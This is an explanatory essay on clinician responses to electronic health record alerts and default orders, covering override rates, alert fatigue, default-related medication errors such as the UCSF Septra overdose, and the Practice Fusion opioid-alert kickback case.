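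Other alerts respond to the patient's condition instead of to an order. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined an alert that 15 primary care clinics tested for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart, with orders for a blood pressure drug and a blood test already selected. If the doctor accepted them, the orders moved to a list where she still had to sign them. She could also override the alert by giving a reason, or click "remind me next visit" without giving one.

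### Where the figure of 49 to 96 percent comes from

Papers often state that clinicians override 49 to 96 percent of alerts. The range comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of 17 papers, nine of which gave override rates. Later papers sometimes cite a different source for it. For example, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) cites a review from 2014.

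The nine studies appeared between 2000 and 2004, and some of their override rates fall outside the range. The table of results, as reprinted in the lead reviewer's doctoral thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009), includes a rate of 27 percent for serious overdose warnings. Another study in the table had rates of 35 percent for drug interactions and 43 percent for contraindications. The reviewers treat the overdose warnings as an exception and attribute the other two rates to an unusual way of sorting alerts.

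The two ends of the range also measure overrides of different types of warnings. The low end, 49 percent, was one hospital's override rate for definite allergy matches, and it rose to 73 percent over five years. The high end, 96 percent, was another study's rate for medium-severity interaction warnings.

Van der Sijs began this research after managing the order entry system at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Doctors there complained to her about useless warnings and admitted that they often confirmed orders without reading them.

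*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a later review of 23 studies, found almost the same range of override rates, 46.2 to 96.2 percent.

### Why recent rates differ so much

| Alert | Period | Number of alerts | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-based painkiller alerts (Massmann and colleagues) | 2020–2024 | 2,361 | 37.4% |
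| Blood pressure alert in kidney disease (Samal and colleagues) | 2021–2022 | 1,243 | 59.6%, with another 14.6% put off to the next visit |
| Drug allergy alerts (Masud and colleagues) | 2023 | 101,492 | 98.9% |

The painkiller alerts at Sanford Health in the United States are for patients with certain variants of a gene that make them break down some anti-inflammatory drugs slowly, so the drugs can build up and cause side effects. When a doctor prescribes one of these drugs for such a patient, the alert is preset to remove the order and offers naproxen instead.

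Emergency doctors and nurses overrode 4 percent of these alerts, compared with 52 percent in family and internal medicine and 57 percent in rheumatology. Much of the gap probably comes from whether the patient had taken such a drug before. Clinicians overrode 3.9 percent of alerts for patients who had never had a prescription for one, 29.2 percent if the last prescription was more than 409 days old, and 74.9 percent if it was more recent. The researchers chose the 409-day cutoff from the same data, which may exaggerate the contrast a little. Emergency departments presumably write more first prescriptions, while family doctors and rheumatologists renew old ones. But earlier prescriptions can't explain the whole gap, because the odds of an override were still 2.7 times as high in primary care after adjusting for them.

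A doctor has some reason to dismiss the warning when a patient has done well on a drug. But the reason isn't conclusive, because stomach bleeding, one of the main dangers, is associated with long-term use at high doses.

Doctors who overrode the blood pressure alert most often said they would repeat the measurement (22.7 percent of all alerts), review the chart (15.1 percent) or talk to the patient (14.4 percent). These are sensible things to do at the start of a visit, before the doctor has seen the patient. One doctor typed "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". (BPA, or best practice advisory, is the software's name for such an alert.)

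The alert still changed what these doctors did. In its randomized trial, patients' care matched the recommendations 49.9 percent of the time if their doctors saw the alert and 34.6 percent if they didn't. Blood pressure also improved more in the first group. Many doctors apparently dismissed the alert but later ordered the treatment themselves, and those dismissals count as failures in the override rate.

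In Birmingham, most of the allergy warnings had a weak basis. Only 9.7 percent were definite matches. In 70 percent of cases the patient had already received the drug at that hospital, and in 52 percent they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Patients with at least one alert had an average of 11 during the year.

### Why an override rate is not an error rate

Suppose a clinician sees 1,000 alerts in a year and overrides 900. Fifty of the 1,000 are warranted, meaning that she should change the order. The table shows two clinicians who fit this description.

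| | Clinician who reads alerts | Clinician who ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted alerts she heeds | 48 | 5 |
| Warranted alerts she overrides | 2 | 45 |
| Unwarranted alerts she heeds | 52 | 95 |
| Unwarranted alerts she overrides | 898 | 855 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of her overrides that are appropriate | 99.8% | 95% |
| Share of warranted alerts she heeds | 96% | 10% |

The clinician in the right-hand column heeds 10 percent of alerts whether or not they are warranted, as she would if she clicked without reading. Yet a reviewer who checked her overrides would approve 95 percent of them, because so few of the alerts were warranted. To tell the two clinicians apart, the reviewer has to judge the alerts they accepted as well as those they overrode, then count how many of the warranted ones each clinician heeded.

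In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the charts for 382 passive alerts in a Seoul emergency department and judged that only 28 of the alerts (7.3 percent) were warranted. The emergency doctors heeded 13 of those 28 (46 percent). Of the 354 unwarranted alerts, they heeded 8 (about 2 percent), and the reviewers couldn't classify another 6.

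The doctors did much better than someone clicking at random, but they missed more than half of the warnings that mattered. This does not show up in the usual measure, the share of overrides that were appropriate, which was 96 percent (340 of 355).

These figures are rough because the researchers drew the sample from 20 of the alerts that doctors overrode most often, and the reviewers agreed only moderately about the alerts and less about the doctors' responses. The review also showed that automatic records of overrides can be wrong. The software's log had classed 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but in at least 155 of those cases the doctor prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours.

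### When reviewers judge the overrides

Most reviewers have judged only the overrides. In the largest such study here, by Karen Nanji and colleagues, doctors in outpatient clinics overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, according to the trade publication HealthExec. Reviewers judged 53 percent of the overrides appropriate on average, but the share ranged from 92 percent for allergy warnings to 12 percent for warnings about patients with poor kidney function, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*.

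Three other studies looked at particular kinds of warning. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight, Nanji and colleagues, 2014) examined kidney warnings. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction warnings in primary care, after the practices had screened out many unimportant ones. Its reviewers sampled overrides only from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. EHRIntelligence, another trade publication, describes a study of kidney warnings for hospital patients at Brigham and Women's.

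| Warnings | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, all drug alerts (Nanji) | 53% | 53% |
| Outpatients, kidney (Nanji) | 78% | 12% |
| Outpatients, kidney (Cho and colleagues) | 78.2% | 29.4% |
| Primary care, drug interactions (*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*) | 60% | 68.2% |
| Hospital patients, kidney dose changes (EHRIntelligence) | 100% | 90.5% |

The bottom row has the highest override rate and the highest share of appropriate overrides. Only 12.5 percent of the hospital warnings in that row were appropriate, so doctors who dismissed all of them were usually right. But with 37,100 warnings, about 3,500 of the dismissals were mistakes at that rate.

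The outpatient kidney warnings are more troubling. Of every 100 in Nanji's study, doctors overrode 78, and 88 percent of those overrides were inappropriate:

78 × 0.88 ≈ 69 warranted warnings overridden

Doctors accepted the other 22. If all 22 were warranted, doctors heeded 22 of 91 warranted warnings, or 24 percent. That is an upper limit, and the same calculation for Cho's study gives 28 percent. This calculation counts every inappropriate override as a warranted warning that the doctor missed, and it relies on reviewers who judged the cases afterwards from records.

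Most overrides do no detectable harm. In three of the early studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, drug-related injuries followed 2.3 to 6 percent of overrides. Of the two that assessed preventability, one found that preventable injuries followed 0.8 percent of overrides, and the other found none. But Masud and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate overrides carried six times the risk of such an injury. Dismissed alerts also contributed to one well-known antibiotic overdose.

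### Alert fatigue and broken alerts

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, a term researchers use in more than one sense. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish overload from desensitization, or habituation. Overloaded clinicians get so many uninformative alerts that they can't pick out the useful ones, while habituated clinicians respond less and less to an alert as it becomes familiar. A hospital can reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts, but habituation might call for redesigning or retiring old alerts, even accurate ones.

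Ancker and colleagues tested both ideas on about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City received between 2010 and mid-2013. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats of ones the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent less likely for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

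This looks like overload, though some of the effect may be reverse causation. A reminder about an overdue vaccine presumably stops once the doctor orders the vaccine and returns if she dismisses it. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then see more of them, and more repeats, no matter why they dismiss them.

The researchers followed six new reminders and found no sign of habituation, as clinicians did not become less likely to accept them in the months after launch. Six is a small number, however, and they cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

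The drug alerts were harder to study because the typical clinician received about 1,000 a year and accepted essentially none. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9 percent and physicians 0.2 percent. Clinicians who don't rely on alerts may not find them tiring. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because the alerts at their workplace were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them.

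Some alerts are often dismissed because they malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert at Mayo Clinic's hospitals in the first half of 2023, excluding drug interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven kinds accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these about 95 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the rest.

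The worst alert reminded doctors to verify the drugs that a new patient took at home. It appeared about 303,000 times in six months, and staff overrode it 99 percent of the time. Pharmacists and doctors shared the task, and the alert appeared if a doctor opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert prompted nurses to request a suicide assessment. It appeared if the patient's long-term problem list included any diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient was in the hospital for something else.

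An alert can also go wrong without being changed. Overrides of a warning about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023, but technical staff found no fault in its logic and no recent changes to it. The rise came just after Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The designers had also built the alert for infection control staff monitoring patients, and the hospital later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors.

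### A warning that was hard to dismiss

Hospitals can make warnings harder to dismiss. Researchers led by Brian Strom tested this at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia, starting in August 2006. Their warning concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. A doctor who wanted both drugs couldn't simply click past the warning, called a near-hard stop, and usually had to call the pharmacy.

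The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the near-hard stop or to standard practice. They counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. According to Penn Medicine, 57.2 percent of alerts were successful with the near-hard stop, compared with 13.5 percent with standard practice.

The university's review board ended the trial after six months because the near-hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. Two had to wait for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. Penn Medicine says none of them came to harm.

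The near-hard stop triggered 194 times. Compared with standard practice, it prevented roughly 85 orders (44 percent of 194), or about 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which the order data don't show. A doctor can usually find another antibiotic, but a patient with a dangerous infection or clot may not be able to wait for treatment.

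### Prompts to stop risky drugs

A trial published in JAMA in January 2026 judged alerts by what doctors later prescribed rather than by how they closed the alert. It covered drugs that guidelines recommend avoiding or limiting in older people: benzodiazepines (a type of sedative), some other sleeping pills, and strongly anticholinergic drugs, which block one of the body's chemical messengers. Lauffenburger, who led the trial, notes in a presentation of it, *Impact of behavioral science-based electronic health record tools on deprescribing* (2026), that long-term users have a 30 percent higher risk of falls and hospital stays.

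The researchers randomly assigned primary care doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital to one of three groups. They followed 1,146 of the doctors' patients aged 65 or older for an average of more than nine months.

| Group | First visit | Later | Patients whose prescribing the doctor reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-commitment | Alert recommending a talk about the drug's risks | Alert at the second visit encouraging the doctor to stop the drug | 36.8% |
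| Booster | Alert encouraging the doctor to stop the drug | Inbox reminder four weeks later | 34.3% |
| Usual care | Nothing | Nothing | 26.8% |

Compared with usual care, the reduction was 40 percent more likely with pre-commitment and 26 percent more likely with the booster, according to a summary by Edita Music for the hospital's parent organization. The alerts came with an order set that included tapering schedules, alternative drugs and instructions for the patient. As far as the records show, doctors rarely used the tapering schedules, ordering a taper for about 1 percent of patients in every group. The improvement came mainly from doctors actively stopping a drug.

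It is less clear whether patients took fewer risky drugs overall. A patient counted as a success if the doctor stopped just one of several risky drugs, and neither prompt significantly reduced the total number of pills or the total dose of sedatives. Lauffenburger suggests that doctors may have substituted other drugs, or that the estimates were too imprecise to show a reduction.

The two prompts were the most promising from an earlier trial of 15 alert designs at another Massachusetts health system. Eight designs appeared when the doctor was ordering a drug, and seven when she opened the visit record. All five designs that reached the trial's second stage appeared when she opened the record. Only eight doctors tried each design in the first stage, so the ranking was rough, but it makes sense that a doctor is more willing to reconsider a drug before she has started to renew it.

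Doctors objected that the kidney disease alert also appeared when they opened a chart. Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared then. One difference is that doctors in Lauffenburger's trial got a second prompt, which came at the next visit in one group and as an inbox reminder away from the patient in the other. She thinks the inbox reminder worked because it reached doctors outside the immediate demands of a visit.

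### Why doctors keep defaults and dismiss warnings

Doctors in Birmingham dismissed 99 in 100 allergy warnings. Doctors also override some defaults. At Penn and Yale, most opioid prescriptions were for a different number of tablets than the preset. However, doctors left about nine in ten default palliative care orders in place.

Doctors may accept defaults and dismiss warnings because both are the quickest way to finish an order. Another possible explanation is that most defaults are right and most warnings are wrong, so doctors are using their judgment in both cases.

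If speed is what matters, a preselected order should lose its power when signing it is no longer the fastest option. The kidney disease alert allows a rough test, because it included a preselected blood test. Doctors accepted the test in 28.2 percent of alerts and then signed 32.5 percent of those orders:

0.282 × 0.325 ≈ 9 percent

At Hershey, doctors needed an extra click to leave out a preselected blood test, and they ordered the tests for nearly 60 percent of transfusions. The kidney alert also preselected its test, but ordering it required accepting the alert and then signing a separate order before the visit had begun. The tests and patients were different, so medical judgment could explain some of the difference in ordering.

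The Philadelphia trial of the near-hard stop also supports this explanation. Clinicians persisted with 86.5 percent of the orders under standard practice but only 42.8 percent under the near-hard stop. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the warnings were more accurate in one group than in the other. However, the near-hard stop may also have drawn attention to a danger that some clinicians would have missed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the added effort.

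At Sanford, the preset response to the painkiller alerts was to remove the drug for every patient, yet clinicians overrode it for 3.9 percent of first-time users and 74.9 percent of recent users. Speed can't explain that difference, and clinicians were evidently taking the patient's history into account. The doctors in Seoul also heeded warranted alerts far more often than unwarranted ones.

But if doctors dismissed warnings only because the warnings were wrong, they would heed most of the right ones, and with outpatient kidney warnings they heeded at most about a quarter. They should also distinguish between stronger and weaker warnings. In Birmingham they barely did:

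| Allergy warnings in Birmingham | Override rate |
|---|---|
| Patient had received the drug before | 98.9% |
| No record that the patient had received it | 98.8% |
| Recorded reaction was not life-threatening | 98.9% |
| Recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening | 98.5% |

Doctors there told the researchers that they often expect these alerts and dismiss them by picking a meaningless reason, such as the default.

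The two explanations probably work together. When nearly all warnings of one kind are wrong, doctors learn to dismiss them unread, because doing so is fast and almost always harmless. They then dismiss the occasional correct warning too. Doctors see alerts like Sanford's less often and have more reason to read them. If so, removing wrong warnings should help, but perhaps slowly, because doctors would first have to notice that the remaining ones were worth reading. A hospital could test this by silencing the wrong warnings for a random half of its doctors and seeing whether those doctors began to heed more of the correct ones.

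## Defaults that were wrong, and prompts that were bought

Most defaults suit most patients, so accepting one is usually harmless, and only a wrong default shows whether the clinician was checking. Incident reports from Pennsylvania, interviews in English hospitals and the histories of two overdoses show that clinicians sometimes sign a wrong value even when they know the right one, but not how often they catch such errors. Clinicians also can't easily tell who chose what appears on their screens, or why. One American EHR company let an opioid maker help design a prompt that appeared about 230 million times.

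### What 324 incident reports describe

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency that collects hospitals' reports of errors and near misses, analyzed 324 reports about defaults in EHRs. The most common problem, in 200 reports, was wrong timing, such as a dose scheduled too soon after the last one. Another 71 reports described wrong doses, and 28 involved automatic stops, which end a drug order after a set period unless a clinician renews it.

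Preset medication times may be wrong so often because hospitals choose them to coordinate staff work as well as to suit the patient. A doctor who is thinking about the drug and the dose may also not consider the time at all.

About half of the reports (168) indicated where the wrong value came from. In 128 of these, someone had failed to change a default. In 16, the software had filled in details the user had left blank, and in 19 it had overwritten a value the user had typed. The 19 are a different kind of failure, because those users had entered their own value, as a careful clinician should.

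Few of the errors hurt anyone. Hospitals classed 314 of the 324 as errors without harm and six as unsafe conditions. The other four patients suffered temporary harm:

- One received too much of a muscle relaxant because a clinician accepted the default dose.
- One received an extra dose of morphine because the default time was too soon after the previous dose.
- One developed a fever after an automatic stop canceled an antibiotic.
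- One had rising sodium levels because nurses did not give a drug that the patient needed. A default note said to give it "per respiratory therapy", so the nurses thought the respiratory therapists were doing it.

### Why the reports can't give a rate

To find out how often clinicians catch a wrong default, we would need to know how many wrong defaults they saw:

share caught = wrong defaults changed ÷ wrong defaults shown

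The Pennsylvania reports give neither number. A doctor who notices a wrong time and corrects it has no error to report. If she misses it, the error reaches the agency only if somebody else notices it and reports it. The analysts started with 1,249 reports from June 2004 to February 2013, picked out the 487 that contained the word "default" and confirmed that 324 were relevant, according to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*. This search would have missed a report that said "the computer put in the wrong time" without using the word "default".

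Pennsylvania's reporting system, which the trade publication DecisionHealth calls mandatory, still misses errors that nobody notices. The number of reports also depends heavily on the questions on the form. In April 2015 the agency added a question about whether health software had contributed to the error. Reports of medication errors involving software then rose from 274 in the second quarter of that year to 397 in the fourth, according to Lawes and Grissinger's *Medication Errors Attributed to Health Information Technology* (2017). Hospital software is unlikely to have become 45 percent more dangerous in six months, so the added question probably explains much of the increase.

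Direct measurement suggests that many default errors go unreported. *Finding Fault With the Default Alert* (Baysari, 2013) describes a study by Baysari and her colleagues of two commercial prescribing systems. Doctors failed to change a wrong default time 17 times per 100 admissions with one system and 3 times per 100 with the other. Even at the lower rate, a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would have about 600 of these errors annually. The Pennsylvania analysts found little more than half that number, for defaults of every kind, in more than eight years of statewide reports.

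But Baysari's rates don't show how vigilant the doctors were either, because they don't include how many wrong times the doctors saw. Missing 17 per 100 admissions would mean the doctors caught 15 percent if they had seen 20, but 99 percent if they had seen 1,700.

### The pharmacist as the second check

Pharmacists in English hospitals review what doctors prescribe, so they see many of the defaults that doctors miss. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* reports on focus groups with 16 pharmacists and 11 doctors at hospital groups in Birmingham and London. Both professions described doctors accepting a standard dose by mistake and pharmacists asking them to correct it. One Birmingham doctor estimated, without a count, that "easily 30–40%" of pharmacists' notes concerned doses different from the standard one.

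Staff said the problem was worst on admissions wards. Doctors there are often recording what a patient already takes at home, so the correct dose is whatever that patient takes, even if it isn't the usual one. One pharmacist doubted that defaults were useful for this task at all.

The software also made mistakes slower to fix. Pharmacists could write small corrections on a paper chart, but in these systems they had to ask a doctor to change the order, and the doctor often couldn't tell whether the odd dose was a mistake. One doctor gave the example of a patient who had been taking 10 milligrams of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and was prescribed 5. A doctor covering the ward at night would leave the order alone, because somebody might have had a good reason to lower the dose. Another doctor described changing such orders on the assumption that the default had caused them.

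Either doctor could be wrong, because a prefilled 5 milligrams is weak evidence of what the first doctor intended. If she had written the number by hand, her colleagues would at least have known that she chose it. A default can therefore cause an error and make it harder for the next person to recognize.

Pharmacists at another English hospital had similar complaints about dose times. McLeod, Karampatakis and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of implementing a hospital electronic prescribing and administration system*, interviewed six of them about seven weeks after the hospital introduced new software. One said that if a doctor ordered a twice-daily antibiotic at 10 in the morning, the software might schedule the first dose for 10 at night. The doctor had to remember to order an immediate dose as well, and some forgot. A twelve-hour delay can matter a great deal in a serious infection.

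The pharmacists believed that errors had become more common with the new software. McLeod and colleagues point out that the pharmacists were also reviewing prescriptions more thoroughly than before, so they may simply have been finding more of the errors.

### When the prescriber knew the right dose

Baysari analyzes the case of a 33-year-old man with epilepsy whose doctors planned to send him home on 500 milligrams of phenytoin once a day. The software defaulted to three times a day. The resident, who didn't know the system well, failed to notice, and the man went home with a prescription for 1,500 milligrams a day.

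The resident's own discharge note gave the correct frequency, so inattention probably explains the error. Ignorance can't explain it, and neither can the idea that doctors treat defaults as expert advice.

The resident overrode the software's warning about the high dose. The hospital's pharmacy probably missed or overrode a warning too, and the patient's local pharmacy filled the prescription without questioning it. He took the drug for two days before his mother noticed that he was having trouble walking and contacted his doctors. The harm was temporary, and the hospital changed the default to once a day.

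Doctors often divide phenytoin into smaller doses, so three times a day was a plausible default. It became dangerous when the software combined it with a dose meant for once a day. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a mismatch between a number a doctor typed and a detail the software supplied caused a much larger overdose.

### How one tablet became 38½

Robert Wachter, then head of hospital medicine at UCSF, made this error the core of his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*. In 2013, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia came to UCSF's children's hospital for a colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic condition that causes repeated infections, and he was supposed to get a single tablet of Septra, a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the Philadelphia trial of the near-hard stop.

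According to Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, the resident first entered the order in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a common way to calculate children's doses. A pharmacist told her to change it to make the dose 160 milligrams. She typed 160, thinking this was the total. But the software defaulted to the unit last used for the order, so it recorded 160 milligrams for every kilogram the boy weighed.

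The accounts of the correct dose (160 milligrams, or one tablet) and of the overdose (38½ tablets) imply that he weighed about 38.5 kilograms:

160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg

6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The number of tablets was so large because it equaled his weight in kilograms. Salber and KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) both give 38½ tablets, while Wachter says 39 in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows* (2015). Both may describe the same order, because 38 whole tablets and one half tablet make 39 pieces.

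Several people and machines then handled the order. The table is based on Salber's summary and GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), which reports what the nurse later told Wachter.

| Step | Information available | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | The 160 she had typed, with a unit left over from her first order | She took it for the total dose, and the order went ahead |
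| Pharmacist | The correct dose, which the pharmacist had just given the resident | The wrong order still got through |
| Dispensing robot | The order | It processed the order in place of a pharmacist |
| Nurse | A pile of wrapped tablets that seemed like a lot | She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and scanned the barcode instead |
| Barcode scanner | The tablet and the order | It confirmed that the order was for 39 |
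| Patient | Half a cup of tablets, and his mother's warning that he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure | He swallowed them all |

Hours later he had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived.

On-screen warnings didn't prevent the overdose either, and GBH lists them among its contributing factors. The medical news site MDedge attributes the failure to the EHR itself, which showed everyone involved the same wrong dose.

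The many steps at UCSF gave less protection than a hospital might expect, because they were not independent. If four independent checkers each missed one error in ten, all four would miss only one in 10,000. But the robot and the scanner both worked from the order, so they could catch a departure from it but not a mistake in it. The nurse had an independent reason for doubt, her own sense of how many pills people take, but she tried to settle the doubt with the scanner, which could only check the pills against the order.

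She also had reasons to distrust her own judgment. She had worked at the hospital for ten months, was covering a ward she didn't know, and wondered whether the boy was in a research program. Wachter told GBH that people defer to technology because they are "so used to it being righter than we are". Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, right or wrong, without enough checking. Bokser (2013), in *A Weighty Mistake*, uses the similar term "automation complacency" for a risk that order entry can bring to weight-based dosing in children.

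Wachter still thinks that computers make care better and safer overall, and he says he would avoid a hospital without electronic records. The overdose is also famous because every check failed, so it is a poor guide to how often checks fail. Lawes and Grissinger describe an order for 65,610 milligrams of aspirin that a pharmacist caught. The patient's list of home drugs wrongly showed 810 tablets a day, which at 81 milligrams each comes to that amount. The doctor reordered the drug from the list and overrode the maximum-dose warnings. But the order needed a pharmacist's approval, and the pharmacist alerted the doctor, who corrected it to 81 milligrams.

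In the same reports, hospitals mentioned 26 warnings that had appeared to doctors, nurses or pharmacists. Only three led anyone to change what they were doing. That proportion makes warnings look less effective than they are, since a warning that works usually leaves no error to report.

### The prompt that an opioid maker paid for

All these defaults were honest mistakes or reasonable settings applied to the wrong patient, but someone could also choose what doctors see for reasons unrelated to patients. In January 2020 Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, admitted soliciting and taking a kickback to influence opioid prescribing through its EHR, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The $145 million settled the criminal case and several civil claims. In *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government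 Investigations*, the Department of Justice later identified the payer as Purdue Pharma, the seller of OxyContin. Purdue pleaded guilty to its part in November 2020.

According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, the company gave its EHR to doctors for free and earned money partly by creating alerts for drug companies. Practice Fusion and Purdue first discussed a tool for screening patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but instead developed an alert to sell more extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly and carry a greater risk of overdose. Purdue was concerned that doctors had become wary of high doses, and Practice Fusion saw this as an opportunity. It forecast that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue, and Purdue's marketing department paid nearly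 $1 million for it.

The alert went live in July 2016 and had three stages. It first prompted clinicians to record a pain score, then suggested a longer questionnaire for patients with chronic pain or repeated scores of 4 or more out of 10. The third stage called for a treatment plan and offered a menu of nine options in alphabetical order. "Opioid Therapy" was sixth, among options that included physical therapy and "Pain resolved". Its entry named extended-release opioids in parentheses, which Purdue's marketers had requested.

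National guidelines published that March recommended trying other treatments first and, if a patient needed an opioid, starting with an immediate-release one. People designing the alert at both companies had read the guidelines but left these recommendations out. The menu therefore gave extended-release opioids the same prominence as physical therapy, even for patients who had never taken an opioid.

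The size of the alert's effect on prescribing is unclear. By the end of November 2016 it had appeared to 97,000 clinicians, and Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescriptions were shifting toward extended-release opioids. The Department of Justice says that clinicians who received the alert prescribed these drugs at a higher rate than those who did not. But it doesn't give the size of the difference, and the alert was not randomly assigned. Its later stages appeared only for patients in pain, so the clinicians who saw it may have had more patients who were candidates for opioids.

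This was an alert, not a default, since the menu had no preselected option and a doctor who ignored it prescribed nothing. But the case bears on defaults because a company or committee that can write an alert can usually also decide which box starts checked, and doctors can't see its motives on the screen. This alert was presented to them as what the department calls "objective medical guidance".

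Even a careful doctor who read every word would have had trouble detecting the problem. Doctors use each of the treatments on the menu, and opioids suit some patients. The selection and the reason for it were wrong, and both were visible only in emails between the companies. A paid default could be even more effective than a paid alert.

Practice Fusion's civil settlement also covered 13 other alerts that drug companies had allegedly sponsored, though no court ruled on those claims. The criminal agreement required the company to publish documents about its conduct and to have an independent body approve any future sponsored alert. In 2022 the company and prosecutors settled a dispute over whether it had kept to the agreement, according to the Department of Justice's *United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations*. Practice Fusion denied breaking it but paid a $200,000 fine and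 accepted an 11-week extension.

### The argument over steering doctors

Halpern, Ubel and Asch argued in 2007 that some default is unavoidable, so hospitals should choose it well. A default is unavoidable for checkboxes, because the software's original setting applies if the hospital doesn't choose one. This is less true of the number of tablets, because a hospital can leave that field blank.

A good default is also harder to choose when patients differ. The Bronx default of 10 opioid tablets was probably right for many patients but may have been too low for some of those on stronger drugs. Prescribers were supposed to judge which patients needed more.

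One of critics' two main worries is hidden steering. A doctor who, like the surgeons interviewed in Michigan, doesn't know that her hospital changed a default number can't object to the change. Supporters can reply that she is free to enter a different one, but that helps only if she looks at the field.

Defaults can work even when hospitals disclose them. Opioid prescriptions still shrank after an emergency department at UCSF announced its lower default. A hospital that would be embarrassed to announce a default and explain its purpose should probably not use it. Practice Fusion's alert fails this test. An employee told colleagues to keep the projected return out of the written proposal to Purdue, and the materials the company later supplied for Purdue's legal review did not explain the commercial aim.

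The other worry is that doctors will stop using their judgment. In the Relias Media article *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks*, Rishi Agrawal, a pediatric hospital doctor in Chicago, sees benefits in defaults but warns of "putting some processes on autopilot". According to the article, he thinks order sets should not generally open with all their drugs already checked.

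Baysari makes a related point about default times, which save typing but give the doctor the new task of considering whether the time is right for the patient. If checking a filled-in field takes as much thought as completing a blank one, the default saves much less effort for a doctor who checks than for one who doesn't.

This is a good argument against defaults where patients vary and a wrong value is dangerous, but it is less convincing for routine choices. Doctors have limited attention, and those who don't have to think about who makes a statin may have more left for the dose. Removing a default also doesn't guarantee that doctors will think, as the doubtful answers to UCSF's required question about painkillers suggest. If every box starts unchecked, doctors may omit something the patient needs.

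### Owners, review dates and visible defaults

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority recommends that hospitals deal with defaults that have fallen behind clinical practice, a problem that nine of its 324 reports described. A review date for each default would help, but somebody has to do the review. The hospital in the phenytoin case changed its setting only after a patient was hurt. If every default had a named owner with the authority to fix it, doctors and pharmacists would know whom to tell about a bad one.

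The owner could also watch how often clinicians change the value. Frequent changes, like those to the platelet test at Hershey, are a strong hint that a default does not suit everyone. Repeated notes from pharmacists about the same drug would be another. A default that nobody changes still needs a review, because people may be overlooking it.

The agency also advises hospitals to consider whether users can easily tell the values they entered from those the system filled in. The software could show defaults in a different color until a clinician confirms or changes them. In Birmingham, this would have helped a doctor judge whether a colleague had deliberately chosen 5 milligrams of amlodipine. At UCSF, it might have alerted the resident that the unit came from her earlier order. The color would stop being useful if it covered most of the screen, so a hospital might reserve it for doses, units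 and times.

In the children's hospital software described in *Using a computerized provider order entry system*, a doctor who enters a dose outside the permitted range must type the same number again before she can continue. The software's designers preferred this to asking for a reason, because a doctor can have a good reason for a high dose and still mistype it.

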